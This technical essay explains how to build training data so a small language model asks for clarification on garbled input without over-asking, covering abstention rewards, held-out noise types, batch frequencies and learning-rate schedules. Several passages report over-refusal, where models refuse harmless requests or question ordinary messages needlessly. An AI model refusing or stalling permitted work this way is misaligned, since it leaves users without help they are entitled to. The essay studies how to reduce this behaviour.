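If the training set has 200 examples of an unusual input and no look-alikes, the model can always choose its reply from the string alone. With 200 of each, that works only half the time, so the model has to use the context. Equal numbers are a reasonable starting point. Eight groups of 200 look-alikes add another 1,600 examples, and 76,800 ordinary ones complete the set.

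Safety researchers already use this method on a related problem: models that refuse harmless requests because they look dangerous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes several collections of such requests. XSTest showed that unsafe-looking wording can trigger a refusal, and FalseReject provides 16,000 harmless but suspicious-looking training prompts in 44 categories. In tests on OR-Bench, safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. These collections don't cover garbled text, but the same trade-off likely applies to it.

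### Evidence on training models to abstain

The closest evidence in a small model comes from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The training rewards correct answers to answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it rewards abstaining and correctly stating what is missing. The model improved at both and kept its strong performance on answerable questions.

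This is encouraging because it shows that a model of this size can learn to abstain while still answering ordinary questions. However, the unanswerable questions had a clear meaning, like a word problem that leaves out a number. Learning to ask for a missing number prepares a model for incomplete requests like "remind me to buy", but it may help little with "gpsn", where there is no question to complete.

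The penalty for a mistake can also guide the training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which trains models to answer or abstain depending on how costly an error would be. In a simple version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $\lambda$ points. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

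If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. A high penalty suits questions about unfamiliar medicines, while a toy that makes up stories can use a low one. Random keystrokes have no right answer, so the probability of being right, $p$, is 0 and any penalty favours abstaining. If only correct answers affect the score, a wrong guess loses no points, so the scoring never favours abstaining.

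Abstention learned in one setting may not carry over to another. A model that learns to say it doesn't know about invented medicines may still make up facts about an imaginary village. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning did not generalise well across subjects and models, and other work in which further tuning weakened it. So if a manufacturer later tunes the assistant to sound like a dinosaur, the new training data should include some of the abstention examples.

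For garbled input, it is still largely unknown how many needless refusals this causes. Chen and colleagues ran into needless questions with split requests, but no published study seems to have trained a small model to ask about mash and then counted how often it questions ordinary messages. The 1,600 look-alikes are a precaution, and testing is needed to show whether they are enough.

### Holding out whole kinds of noise

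A random tenth of the examples makes a weak test set. If one template produced both training and test messages, a model can pass by learning the template. The developer should keep all the examples from a given person, template or program in the same set, either training or test.

The developer should keep some kinds of noise out of training and use them only for testing. These could include text garbled by encoding errors, random typing on a French keyboard and invented place names. If the model asks good questions about familiar kinds of random typing but invents a request when it gets the French kind, it has learned to handle particular patterns but not the general response. Training on the French kind would then raise the score, but the developer would have to hold out another kind of noise to test how the model handles unfamiliar input.

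The final test needs real messages from the intended users, because they will make mistakes that no generator produced. Its results should show separately how often the model abstains when it should and how often it abstains needlessly. The ordinary messages in the test should include the look-alikes.

### Counting how often the model sees each kind

A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, so the number of unusual examples per batch matters as well as the total. With a batch size of $B$ and a share of $s$, the average number per batch is $Bs$. If the order is random, the chance that a batch contains none is about $(1-s)^B$. For 80,000 examples in batches of 64:

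| Share | Examples | Average per batch | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 200 | 0.16, or one every 6.25 batches | 85% |
| 1% | 800 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 1.28 | 27% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 3.2 | 4% |

*GlubLM* (Sepede, 2026) gives realistic numbers for a small project. It describes a hobby model with 36 million parameters and a data set of 80,000 generated conversations, and the suggested training command uses batches of 64.

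In the worked design, unusual input makes up 2% of the examples, or 1.28 per batch. That 2% is split equally among eight kinds, so each makes up only 0.25%, and keyboard mash comes up once every 6.25 batches on average. With random order the gaps vary, and about one time in 25, a batch with mash would be followed by at least 20 batches without any. Small models can lose the ability to do a rare task between examples of it, so it makes sense to place the examples at regular intervals.

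Larger batches are more likely to include unusual input. With 1,024 examples in each batch, a 0.25% share gives an average of 2.56 unusual ones, although each example then has less influence on the update.

The share of examples can also overstate the share of the training. Many training programs average the loss over all the reply tokens in a batch, and requests for clarification are short. If they average 15 tokens and ordinary replies average 150, the 2% of examples that contain unusual input supply only

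$$\frac{0.02\times15}{0.02\times15+0.98\times150}\approx0.2\%$$

of the tokens that count. The developer can give these examples more weight or include more of them, but should not make the replies longer just to fill the quota.

No experiment has established what share of the curriculum should be keyboard mash. A developer could find out with little compute by training copies of the same model with shares of 0.25%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and measuring how often each copy abstains needlessly.

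### Spreading examples out or saving them for last

Spreading examples of unusual input over the whole training run keeps every update balanced, but each kind may be too rare for the model to retain. Saving them for a final stage solves that problem by grouping many together, but it creates other problems.

One is the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the model's parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Suppose it stays constant for the first 80% of the run and then falls steadily to zero. Examples spread evenly over the run get an average of 90% of the peak rate, while examples saved for the last 2% get an average of 5%. By this rough measure, each late example has one-eighteenth of the effect.

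Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted so that the best text came last. This order clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant, but it lost much of its advantage when the rate fell during training, as it usually does. That may explain why earlier studies found so little benefit from ordering data.

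Luo and colleagues propose two remedies. The developer can stop lowering the learning rate at about a third of its peak, or keep it constant and average the parameters of the last few saved versions of the model. Together, the remedies raised average benchmark scores by 1.64% over training on randomly ordered data with the usual learning-rate schedule. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model that averages the parameters of six versions saved late in training, while the learning rate was fixed.

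The learning rate schedule also affects whether adding better text late in training helps. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of carefully selected text in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell along a cosine curve from early on. Both schedules went from 0.001 to 0.0001. At the start of the final tenth, the first was still at 0.001, while the cosine schedule would already have fallen to about 0.00012, which left the model much less opportunity to adapt to the new mixture.

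These experiments concern good text in pre-training. A final tuning stage of keyboard mash and clarifying questions also carries the opposite risk, because the last data in tuning often has the greatest influence. If every example in that stage ends in a question, the model can reduce its loss by asking a question whatever the user typed. With a high learning rate, it could lose the ability to answer requests such as "Weather Leeds tomorrow".

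Ordinary requests and look-alikes therefore belong in the final stage too. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) supports mixing earlier data into later training, though not for this purpose.

For the 80,000-example set, the safer first attempt is to spread the unusual examples evenly and keep the same mixture throughout training. If the model still answers keyboard mash as if it were a request, the developer can raise the share in the final tenth from 2% to perhaps 5% and raise the share of look-alikes by the same amount. The developer can then compare the two versions on the held-out messages.
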